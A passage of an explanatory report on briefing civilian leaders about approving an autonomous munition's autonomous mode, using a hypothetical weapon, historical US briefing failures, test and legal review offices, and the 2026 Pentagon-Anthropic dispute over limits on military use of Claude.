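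Operating limits are easiest to understand on a map that shows the requested area beside the kind of terrain used in the tests. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them. Its risk was very low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, it ignored surface ships, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The Lapwing has no such natural protection, so its limits have to come from software or from orders. The leader should know which limits depend on software and which on orders, because software may stop a munition from leaving the area a crew has marked, but only orders and training stop a tired crew from marking the wrong area.

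When describing the tests, the briefer should express one result as a number of vehicles and name the most important untested condition. For the Lapwing, the briefer should say that 2,000 munitions could make up to 20 wrong engagements, rather than that there were "no errors in 300 flights".

The briefer then explains how the weapon fails and how anyone would find out. Stumborg and colleagues include the recording of a system's inputs, actions and outcomes among their 13 categories of risk, and the Lapwing's recording is lost when it explodes. Deveraux recommends fixed procedures for reporting and investigating mishaps, perhaps with a shared database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. The briefer should tell the leader who would discover a bad strike, even if it would be a local journalist, and how long that would take.

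The briefer should answer "Who can stop it?" separately for a munition already in the air and for all later launches. Each answer should include a job title, a time in seconds or minutes, and what happens under jamming.

The briefer then presents the alternatives, including a weapon under human control and sending nothing at all. The American military faced a very similar choice with LOCAAS, a small munition that, according to CNAS, it developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles, and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with larger areas or longer searches. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something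 to attack. LOCAAS never went to war, so nobody can tell whether those leaders were right. The case shows that refusing a weapon that works is a normal outcome, and a briefer who omits that option makes part of the decision for the civilian leaders.

Disagreements among advisers come next, and they can easily be lost before the meeting. A former Pentagon official told Davidson and colleagues that the department's civilian and military staffs try to agree before going to the White House because "if we're on the same page, we have two votes". This is understandable, but it can deprive the leader of the most useful information the advisers have. American law gives some protection by requiring the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, when advising the president or the defence secretary, to also present the view of any other chief who has submitted a dissent.

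Briefers can also express disagreement in numbers. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60 per cent, while other analysts put it at 40, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). The average of such estimates may be a figure nobody believes, so a leader learns more by asking which evidence the two sides read differently.

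The briefing ends with recommended terms. Each should address a weakness that the leader has just heard about. For example, the approval might have a time limit because the traffic estimate will become outdated. A term that addresses no weakness probably doesn't belong there.

Staff can use the 565 questions from Stumborg and colleagues as a checklist while they prepare the briefing. They should raise a question with the leader only if they couldn't answer it and the answer might change the decision.

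### Options or one recommendation

After presenting the alternatives, the officer has to decide how strongly to recommend one. Many senior American officers call their recommendation their "best military advice". The phrase was in use by the time Air University (2015) published a commentary with that title by General James Cartwright, a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

*Why "Best Military Advice" is Bad for the Military* (Golby and Karlin, 2018) argues that officers should drop the idea of "best military advice". According to the Niskanen Center's summary, the phrase implies that military views are superior to civilian ones and makes a recommendation sound like an ultimatum. It narrows the leader's options, makes it harder for military means to serve political ends, and ignores the services' own bureaucratic interests. Golby and Karlin add that the phrase has no basis in statute,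 doctrine or professional norms. The claim about doctrine is open to question, given how NDU Press describes the purposes of joint planning.

The objection about political ends is the most serious of these for the Lapwing. An officer who says "my best military advice is to allow the autonomous mode" has combined a professional estimate of what the weapon will do with a view on how many civilian vehicles are worth risking. A minister who disagrees only about the risk will still seem to be overruling an expert, and if the advice leaks, much of the public will side with the officer.

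But a bare list of options also has faults. Staff can pad it with two options that no sensible person would choose. It lets an officer avoid the risk of recommending the wrong one, and a minister without military experience may reasonably want to know what someone with 30 years of experience would do. Golby and Karlin themselves think people should consider why the phrase is popular rather than dismiss it. Civilians who give little guidance and then resent the advice they get may be partly to blame.

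Other writers would still have officers make a recommendation, but would treat it as less authoritative. Golby's earlier article, *Beyond the Resignation Debate*, describes military expertise as imperfect and only one of the things that policymakers should consider. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) urges officers to improve their advice and adapt it as political conditions change. On this view, officers earn autonomy by showing competence and character, and have to keep earning it. The National Defense University introduces new generals and admirals to Golby and Karlin's criticism by assigning their article in its Capstone course, under the heading "The Problem of Best Military Advice".

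A conditional recommendation gives both sides most of what they want, because it leaves the political judgment with the minister and still commits the officer to an answer. The officer first compares the options on the same measures and takes the minister's questions about them, without revealing a preference. The officer then gives a recommendation and states the level of risk it depends on, for instance allowing the autonomous mode if the minister will accept one or two civilian vehicles hit in 200 attacks, and keeping to the confirmation mode otherwise.

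### Words or numbers

A briefer can call a wrong engagement "unlikely" or put its chance at 10 per cent. Many officials prefer words, mainly because they think numbers may make a guess look scientific and so embolden the leader, and that people who think in words may estimate badly when they have to use figures.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested both concerns on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges and 3,017 members of the public recruited online. Most of the officials were lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents.

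A study of how leaders react to estimates used fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Participants read the odds in words or as percentages, chosen at random, so "likely" in one version was "65 per cent" in the other. They then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

At one college, 199 officials read only about a hostage rescue with middling odds. Support for the rescue averaged 5.33 among those who read the odds in words and 4.52 among those who read them in numbers, while support for waiting averaged 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials read all three proposals, with varying odds. Across all their answers, numbers lowered support for acting by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance, but they lowered support for the rescue with middling odds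 by 0.92. Among the public, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points overall.

Numbers made both groups of officials more cautious about the rescue and had no clear effect on their support for the drone strike or the aid. None of the results supported the fear that numbers embolden leaders. Friedman and colleagues point out that more caution isn't always better, because leaders sometimes should act on incomplete information.

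Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had this effect. Part of the reason may be that people can multiply numbers but not words like "likely" and "very likely". In the numerical version of the rescue, there was a 65 per cent chance that the hostages were in the compound and, if they were, an 80 per cent chance of getting them out alive, which gives a 52 per cent chance of success. The words may also have sounded more favourable than the numbers they replaced. Harm to civilians was "unlikely" in one version and had a 35 per cent chance in the other, but earlier research that the paper cites found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16 per cent. A minister who hears "unlikely" could therefore approve an operation believing that the risk to civilians is less than half what the briefer meant.

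The other experiment tested the people who make estimates. The 208 officials and about half of the public sample answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven set phrases. Friedman and colleagues scored them by squaring the gap between each estimate and the truth, so lower scores were better. An estimate of 90 per cent adds 0.81 points if the statement is false and 0.01 if it is true. Officials who used percentages scored 14 per cent worse than those who used phrases, or 6 to 8 per cent worse when the researchers converted the phrases into numbers in other ways. The reason was overconfidence, as people using percentages chose the extremes of the scale more often. Among the better half of the estimators, the difference was not statistically significant.

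Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, followed this with an analysis of 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 58 per cent of the time. Ninety-six per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment. Here they were similarly overconfident whether they used words or numbers, so switching to words would not solve the problem. Two minutes of training reduced their overconfidence significantly.

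People gave these survey answers quickly, without weeks of staff work. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident. The army's staff may therefore do better than the survey suggests, but a minister shouldn't assume so without seeing how the staff's past estimates turned out.

For the Lapwing, the briefer should give the minister numbers and explain where each one comes from. "No more than about two wrong engagements in 200" is calculated from test flights, while "a 70 per cent chance that the traffic estimate is right" is somebody's judgment. The people making such judgments should have the short training first. Friedman also found that officials are especially prone to accepting false statements as true. One precaution is to ask half the staff for the chance that civilians have stayed away from the area and the other half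 for the chance that they have come back. If the answers add up to 130 per cent, at least one is too high, and the minister has reason to doubt both.

When a briefer has to use words for probabilities, the choice of words affects how well people understand them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that people understood lists of probability terms better when researchers had based them on evidence of how people interpret such words than when the lists came from the US National Intelligence Council or Britain's Defence Intelligence. A briefer without a list based on such evidence can write the number beside the word.

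### Asking the leader to explain it back

Doctors and nurses use a method called teach-back to check whether a patient has understood them. The nurse asks the patient to explain the treatment in their own words, because most people say yes when asked "do you understand?" If the patient gets something wrong, the nurse explains it differently and asks again. The nurse presents this as a way to check how clear the explanation was, rather than as a test of the patient.

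The medical evidence is encouraging but modest. *Closing the Loop* (Schillinger and colleagues, 2003) describes recorded visits between 38 doctors and 74 diabetic patients who had trouble with health information. The doctors checked understanding of only about one new idea in eight. Patients whose doctors did check were more likely to have their blood sugar under good control, although those doctors may also have done other things well. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink and colleagues, 2010) describes a randomised trial with 575 patients about to consent to surgery. Those who repeated the main points back scored 71 per cent on a comprehension test, against 68 per cent for the others. Surgical consent is the closer parallel to a weapons approval, because the patient accepts a risk on an expert's advice, but the gain was only three points. Talevski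 and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies of teach-back and found that most reported benefits, but none of this research involved ministers.

The method takes little effort, however, and officers already use a version of it. American commanders have subordinates explain their orders back to them before an operation. But a minister outranks the officer giving the briefing, and few colonels will want to quiz a member of the government. The minister can remove the awkwardness by volunteering, "Let me tell you what I think I'm approving."

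Suppose the minister then says that the Lapwing attacks military trucks and that the crew can call it off if something goes wrong. Both claims are plausible but mistaken. The munition attacks whatever its software classifies as military, and nobody can call it off when communications are jammed. The briefer corrects these points and the minister tries again. An official then adds the minister's final version to the record.

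A quick learner can repeat sentences without understanding them, so the briefer should also ask about a case the briefing didn't cover, such as what happens if the link fails and a school bus drives into the search area. A minister who can work out that the munition may attack the bus, and that nobody could stop it, has understood the autonomous mode.

### A one-page model briefing

In this invented example, the army has already fielded the Lapwing with its autonomous mode locked. A defence minister must decide whether one brigade may unlock it. The test figures are the ones used earlier.

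**Lapwing: use of the autonomous mode by 6th Brigade**

1. **Decision.** The army asks the minister to decide by 18:00 on Thursday whether 6th Brigade may use the autonomous mode in the northern strip, 60 square kilometres of farmland that most civilians left in January. Without a decision the mode stays locked, and the brigade can't use its Lapwings when jamming cuts the link.
2. **After launch.** A crew marks an area and launches. For up to 20 minutes the munition looks for a vehicle that its software classes as military, then dives on it. Nobody sees the vehicle first. If it finds none, it disarms itself and crashes.
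3. **Limits.** Daylight only, no snow, and only inside the strip. Software keeps the munition inside the marked area, but only orders stop a crew from marking the wrong area.
4. **Tests.** There were no wrong engagements in 300 desert flights. The true rate could still be 1 per cent, or two in 200 munitions. In a separate picture trial, the software mistook one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military one. Nobody has tested it on local farm machinery.
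5. **Failure.** Intelligence staff estimate that three in four vehicles in the strip are military. If so, about one attack in 290 would hit a civilian vehicle. If civilians return and only one vehicle in 50 is military, about one attack in three would. A drone will film the strip after each batch, but heavy jamming could delay the pictures by a day.
6. **Stopping it.** An operator can call off a munition only while the link works, and has eight seconds once it dives. The brigade commander can halt further launches within ten minutes by field telephone.
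7. **Alternatives.** The confirmation mode works only when the link does. Drones on fibre-optic cable keep a person in control but reach half the strip. Artillery reaches all of it and would probably hit more bystanders. Using none of these leaves the enemy's supply road open.
8. **Disagreement.** The brigade commander sees a 90 per cent chance that the traffic estimate will hold for two weeks. The chief tester puts it at 60 per cent and would first spend three weeks testing on local farm vehicles.
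9. **Recommended terms.** The chief of defence recommends allowing the mode for 14 days, in batches of five, and only where a drone has surveyed the area within the past hour. Launches stop after any strike on a civilian vehicle. If the minister will not accept one or two such strikes in 200 attacks, the chief recommends keeping the mode locked.

**The minister's decision, in the minister's own words:**

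## How briefings mislead, and independent checks on them

A minister could read a page like the one on the Lapwing, find every line accurate, and still misunderstand the decision. In the best-documented cases of bad advice to American presidents, officers who believed in a plan described it honestly, with few exceptions, but left out something a civilian needed to know.

### A plan that supposedly could not change

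On 13 September 1961, a month after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed President Kennedy on the American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for 1962 (SIOP-62). The political scientist Scott Sagan published the declassified text of the briefing in *International Security* in 1987, though censors had removed the slides and some figures.

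Most of *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961) describes the mechanics of the attack. Planners started with more than 80,000 possible targets and reduced them to 3,729 installations, which they covered with 1,060 aiming points. With at least 14 hours to prepare, American forces could launch 2,244 aircraft and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons.

The plan's 14 "options" suggested more choice than the president had. They differed in how many hours the forces had to get ready, and so in how much the forces could launch. The Chiefs, rather than the president, would pick one. None offered a choice about whether to spare China or the cities.

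Lemnitzer came to that kind of choice near the end. He said the plan was "designed for execution as a whole", although a president could withhold strikes on the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, except those on their defences. A president could also order that no weapon be aimed directly at a city. But Lemnitzer warned that a partial attack would involve "certain grave risks", because later bombers relied on earlier strikes to destroy the defences in their way, and weapons held back might not survive. He added that the Soviets probably couldn't tell a limited attack from a total one, that fallout would kill many millions of people anyway, and that nobody could quickly rework the plan once the president had ordered it.

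Much of this was true. The bombers depended on one another, and many of the weapons were vulnerable on the ground. The Chiefs were also carrying out a decision by President Eisenhower, who in February 1960 had approved attacks on a mix of military and urban-industrial targets. But the planners had made the plan inflexible, and with time they could have made a different one. Kennedy needed to know how many months that would take and how much military effect the change would lose. The briefing gave several arguments against changing the plan but estimated neither. The released text also gives no death toll more specific than "many millions". Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports an estimate that also included 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles. Kennedy was still asking the Chiefs for details about Poland the following January.

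He could have noticed that all the reasons supported the same conclusion, because a real trade-off usually has reasons on both sides. A leader who hears that a plan can't change can ask which limits come from physics, which from the equipment and which from the way somebody wrote the plan, and how long it would take to remove each one. An officer who says that the Lapwing "can't" be restricted to tanks may mean that its camera can't tell a tank from a truck, or that the contractor wants six weeks and a fee to change it.

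Two outsiders examined SIOP-62. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, studied it in November 1960 and reported that it would hit many targets with far more force than necessary. Eisenhower told an aide that the findings frightened him, but let the plan go ahead. Carl Kaysen, an economist on Kennedy's staff, finished a White House study, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), eight days before the briefing. He argued that the plan was drawn up before the Berlin crisis and rested on ideas that might not suit the crisis.

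According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, gave the president a summary of Kaysen's study on 19 September. The same day, he sent Lemnitzer a list of questions about whether the planners could leave out cities, China or Eastern Europe, how much of the destruction was redundant, and what would happen after a false alarm. Lemnitzer replied on 11 October that SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence" and that the next year's plan would be more flexible. Burr concludes that Kennedy was left without a military alternative to a massive attack, and that the options in the next plan were also massive.

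Kaysen's study therefore raised the right questions within a week of the briefing, but it couldn't provide a usable plan, because only the military's planners could write one. Kaysen's own proposal, also alarming, was a limited surprise attack on the Soviets' few long-range missiles. Kaysen thought it would kill fewer people and give the Soviets less reason to attack American cities. He acknowledged the risks, but a president could reasonably have found this more dangerous than having no alternative. An outside adviser gives a leader a second opinion to weigh, but a leader who also wants another usable plan has to order one, say who will write it and set a date.

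### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Earlier in 1961 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was preparing to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles on Cuba's coast to begin overthrowing Fidel Castro. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess the plan. In a memorandum of 3 February, they concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the assessment, later explained that the phrase was a warning, and that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how others read it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled taking it to mean that the plan would probably fail. General David Shoup, head of the Marine Corps and himself one of the Chiefs, thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". The plan's supporters quoted the phrase in their own briefing papers, and Kennedy came to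 believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the invasion. Fifteen years later, Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

Kennedy could have discovered the problem in a minute by asking McNamara and Shoup each to write down a percentage. Even without that word, the memorandum would sound more hopeful than its contents justify.

| Stage | The Chiefs' judgement | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
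| Air attacks | Should succeed | Surprise, and a correct CIA estimate of Cuba's air defences |
| Parachute landing | Should succeed | Nobody opposing it |
| Landing from the sea | Should succeed even against light opposition | Supply arrangements that were "marginal at best" |
| Holding the beachhead | Should resist the first attacks | A Cuban army with no experience of coordinated attacks |
| Ultimate success | "Fair chance" | A large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements |

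Each stage needed the one before it to succeed, so the plan as a whole was less likely to work than the four uses of "should" in the middle column suggest. If each of the five stages had an 80 per cent chance, the whole plan would have had about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵), close to Gray's three in ten. The 80 per cent is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any briefing that describes a chain of steps and calls each one likely.

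Other warnings were further back in the memorandum. The exiles who were to land from the sea had not been trained to do so, and no landing training was scheduled. Only 18 of the 826 men in the ground force had supply duties. The Chiefs had judged the force's fighting quality from second- and third-hand reports. A busy reader would probably have missed most of this, since the summary called the likelihood of initial military success "favorable".

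In mid-March the CIA offered three alternatives to the original landing near the town of Trinidad, and the Chiefs chose the Bay of Pigs. According to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, they added that none of the three was as feasible or as likely to succeed as the Trinidad plan. The "fair chance" assessment therefore applied to a plan that nobody carried out. The exiles landed on 17 April, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. An approver can be misled in the same way if a contractor updates the Lapwing's software and the covering letter still quotes trials of the old version.

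The Chiefs' own memorandum recommended that a team of Army, Navy and Air Force officers independently evaluate the force and its supplies. Officers inspected the force in Guatemala later that month and reportedly put the odds against achieving surprise, on which the air attacks depended, at 85 to 15. Gray wished the memorandum had contained this kind of figure, but the figure doesn't seem to have changed how people in the White House understood the plan. A leader who orders an independent evaluation should ask to receive it directly from the evaluators.

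### Options that led to one answer

In 2009 the problem was the set of options President Obama was given. General Stanley McChrystal, the new American commander in Afghanistan, reported at the end of August that the war might become unwinnable within a year unless the United States changed its approach and sent more forces. The Washington Post published the report in September, while Obama was still deciding how to respond. McChrystal then offered three options: about 85,000 more troops, 40,000, or roughly 10,000 who would mostly train Afghans. The military could hardly have supplied 85,000 troops, and McChrystal did not think the smallest force could turn the war around, so 40,000 was the only option anyone was likely to choose.

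By November the list had four options. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had suggested a version with 30,000 to 35,000 troops, and General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had helped to develop one with 20,000. In *Obama's Wars* (2010), the journalist Bob Woodward reports that Obama complained that he had been given only one real option, because two of the four weren't considered feasible and the other two were nearly the same. Woodward also reports that Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman, had not wanted the 20,000 option to go to the White House, and that Cartwright refused to withhold it.

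The officers had a serious case. In March, Obama had announced a strategy that they understood as a campaign to protect the Afghan population from the Taliban, and McChrystal had worked out how many troops that would take. If 20,000 were too few, presenting that number as an equal alternative would have misled the president in a different way. The civilians also hadn't decided whether they still wanted that campaign or something narrower. In his memoir *Duty* (2014), Gates denies that the officers plotted to force Obama's decision, but admits that their public remarks made it look that way. The officers didn't get everything they wanted. Obama sent 30,000 troops and announced that they would begin to leave in July 2011.

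Even so, a president who wanted to consider a smaller war needed a properly designed plan for one, and the commander who thought it a mistake was the wrong person to write it. When the briefer wants the middle option, and the options on either side fail for reasons the briefer could have predicted, the leader can ask who in the building would choose one of the others and have that person write it up. For example, the army might offer a minister the choice of using the Lapwing's autonomous mode along the whole front, using it in one strip of farmland, or leaving the enemy's supply road open. The minister could also ask the officer in charge of the fibre-optic drones, who might suggest a fourth option.

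### The Pentagon's test office

In each of these cases, somebody in the government already knew of the fact or option that the president lacked. Governments have set up several institutions to help such people get heard. For American weapons, the most important is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to judge their own purchases. The president appoints the director, a civilian, and the Senate confirms the choice. The director's reports go to the defence secretary unedited. A major weapon cannot normally go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions. The director can't veto the weapon, but has no reason to favour it. The director is therefore the official most likely to tell an approver that the Lapwing's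 300 flights covered only 30 different scenes.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memorandum that an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. His argument has some merit, since the services' own test agencies run most of the trials, and people can also die because a useful weapon arrives two years late. But the office exists to check those agencies, and it oversees more than 200 programmes, which is at least four for each of the 46 staff even if they all did nothing else.

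The department's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. Part of the cut may be money the office no longer spends because it is smaller and has no contractors. But the Senate committee's defence bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. That is harder than most of its current work, because someone has to think like the enemy and try things the developers didn't.

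A file without objections from the test office used to be mildly reassuring to an approver, but it may now mean that nobody there had time to read it. The approver can ask how many days the office's staff spent at the trials and whether they chose any of the test conditions.

### What a legal review can settle

Lawyers also review new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States hasn't joined, but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. Reviewers mainly ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether forces can direct it at military targets.

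"The lawyers have approved it" can mislead a minister much as "fair chance" can. A weapon usually passes legal review if forces could use it lawfully in some normal circumstances. The Lapwing might pass because a crew could lawfully send it over an empty desert, so the minister could not infer from the approval that it would be lawful to use over a market town. The minister should ask for the review itself instead of its conclusion, because the useful part is the list of conditions the lawyers assumed. If they assumed "no significant civilian traffic", the operating limits should include that condition.

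The review also depends on other people's evidence. Lawyers can't measure how often a classifier mistakes a farm lorry for a rocket launcher, so if the engineers give them a misleading error rate, the lawyers will confidently base their opinion on it. The 10-day limit that Hegseth set for reviews of counter-drone weapons would leave them little time to notice the problem.

The lawyers work for the department whose weapons they examine, which is less of a problem if they can expect to keep their jobs after giving an unwelcome opinion. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he didn't want military lawyers to act as roadblocks. A new secretary is entitled to legal advisers he trusts, and Hegseth has long argued that overcautious lawyers endanger troops. But a lawyer who remembers the dismissals may list fewer conditions. A minister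 who suspects this can ask for a second opinion from government lawyers outside the defence department, who have less to lose but won't know the weapon as well.

### Red teams and dissenters

A red team is a group with orders to attack a plan or argue against it. In the debate before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, red teams put the chance that bin Laden was there as low as 30 or 40 per cent, while the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put it at 95. Friedman writes that the participants didn't know what to do with the disagreement, and that Obama complained of getting "not more certainty but more confusion".

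Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't show that the red teams did badly, since an event with a 40 per cent chance happens fairly often. Their figures were still of little use as estimates, because people ordered to be sceptical will probably produce a low number. Their reasoning was more useful, because it addressed who else the tall man in the compound might be and what they would expect to see if that were true.

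Red teams are easier to use when they can demonstrate their findings. A team that hides a truck from the Lapwing with 40 dollars' worth of paint doesn't need to persuade anyone that a probability estimate is right. But a red team can work only if someone lets it. If the programme manager picks the members and edits their report, the minister will learn about the problem only after the engineers have a fix for it, or never.

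Unlike red teams, dissenters believe what they say. According to John Rubel, a Pentagon official who was present, General Shoup, one of the Chiefs, objected to SIOP-62 in December 1960, around the time the Chiefs approved it. Shoup said that a plan to kill hundreds of millions of Chinese people in a war that might not involve China was not a good plan. The text of Kennedy's briefing nine months later records only that the Chiefs had approved the plan. When advisers unanimously support something that large, a leader should ask who objected earlier and what happened to the objection.

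The legal duty to pass on a dissent from one of the Joint Chiefs wouldn't help much with the Lapwing, because the best-informed doubts are likely to come from a tester or engineer many ranks below them. The State Department's Dissent Channel is broader. Since 1971 it has let diplomats send written objections to the department's leaders, and its rules forbid reprisals. The dissents rarely reverse a policy, but a defence minister could easily borrow the idea by asking the chief tester for a one-page note that nobody else may edit. The minister would also need to check a year later whether the tester's career had suffered, or the note would be of little use.

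### Scientists from outside

Kistiakowsky and Kaysen were useful partly because neither depended on the Air Force for promotion. Standing committees can do the same work, but more slowly. The Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot shootings of 2003 only after people had died. An adviser needs access to secret data, enough technical knowledge to find the weak point in it, and a direct route to the leader. Independence from the chain of command isn't enough, because an adviser may have other interests.

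Project Meridian is a current example. Hegseth set it up on 30 September 2026 to assess new technologies and recommend how the United States can keep its military advantage. Its leaders are Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups sued in November, alleging that the project broke federal rules on open meetings, access to records and balanced membership. The judge has ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's messages but hasn't decided the case. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, has said that taking part gives companies no advantage in winning contracts.

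People who build autonomous weapons know things about them that a professor doesn't, so excluding them would be foolish. But a minister deciding whether to buy such weapons should not count a panel led partly by a manufacturer as an independent check. The minister would do better to give two or three scientists with no defence contracts a month to examine one weapon.

### When a supplier says its product isn't ready

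Suppliers normally mislead by promising too much. In 2026 the Pentagon had the opposite experience with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 for work such as analysing intelligence and planning operations. Anthropic's terms always forbade using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according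 to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Nobody has publicly reported that the department uses Claude or any similar model in such a weapon. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

The two sides were therefore arguing largely about who decides. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply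 chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems.

The Pentagon's argument starts from civilian control. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for the use of force. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", Fox News reports. There is also a practical argument. Forces that build a product into their operations need to know that it will work in any lawful mission, including one nobody foresaw when they signed the contract, because a commander can't negotiate terms of service during a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier who keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty about whether the product will work in all such missions.

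Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and accepted that the department makes military decisions. Amodei wrote to the department in January that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The restrictions were only contract terms, since the company could neither see how the military used Claude nor stop a use it disliked.

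Whether that last point holds became a central question in court. The government had applied the label under two laws, and the company has won one case and lost another. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the first designation was unlawful, that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a fair process. The judge noted that just before the ban Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which makes little sense if officials feared sabotage. She also wrote that the department can choose any AI supplier it likes.

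On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would add others that blocked authorised missions. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery, but the court found it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement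 of restrictions", ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, while the rest of the government may still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed several similar rulings since 2018.

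An approver can assess Anthropic's technical claim without deciding who should win its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic claimed that its models would fail too often in this role, and that it could therefore refuse to let the military use them that way. The Pentagon's argument about elected leaders is a strong answer to the second claim but doesn't address the first. Even an official who rejects any veto by a supplier needs to know whether the product works. The two sides may agree more on that question than the lawsuits suggest. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that in May two of the appeals judges defended the department's caution by calling such models "unpredictable" and a "fundamental black box". The military's revised targeting doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, according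 to Bloomberg News.

An approver should give a warning like Anthropic's more weight than a supplier's praise, because the company risked an agreement worth up to $200 million by giving it. But Anthropic has its own interest in the matter. It presents itself as a careful developer, so a public stand on safety may win it customers elsewhere. "Not reliable enough" is also as vague as "fair chance" until someone specifies an error rate and conditions. And the warning concerned large general-purpose models. It would apply to the Lapwing if such a model chose where to search, but it is little help in judging a small program that only classifies vehicles.

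The dispute may also affect what other suppliers are willing to write down. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, is also one of the Lapwing's approvers, as under secretary for research and engineering. A manufacturer with doubts about its classifier could easily conclude that it's safer to leave them out of the file. An approver can make that harder by requiring every supplier, before it gets the contract, to list the conditions in which its product has failed and those in which the supplier wouldn't rely on it. "Any lawful use" gives the military the right to ignore the list, but the approver will at least have seen it, and will have a reason to order more range tests if it's empty.

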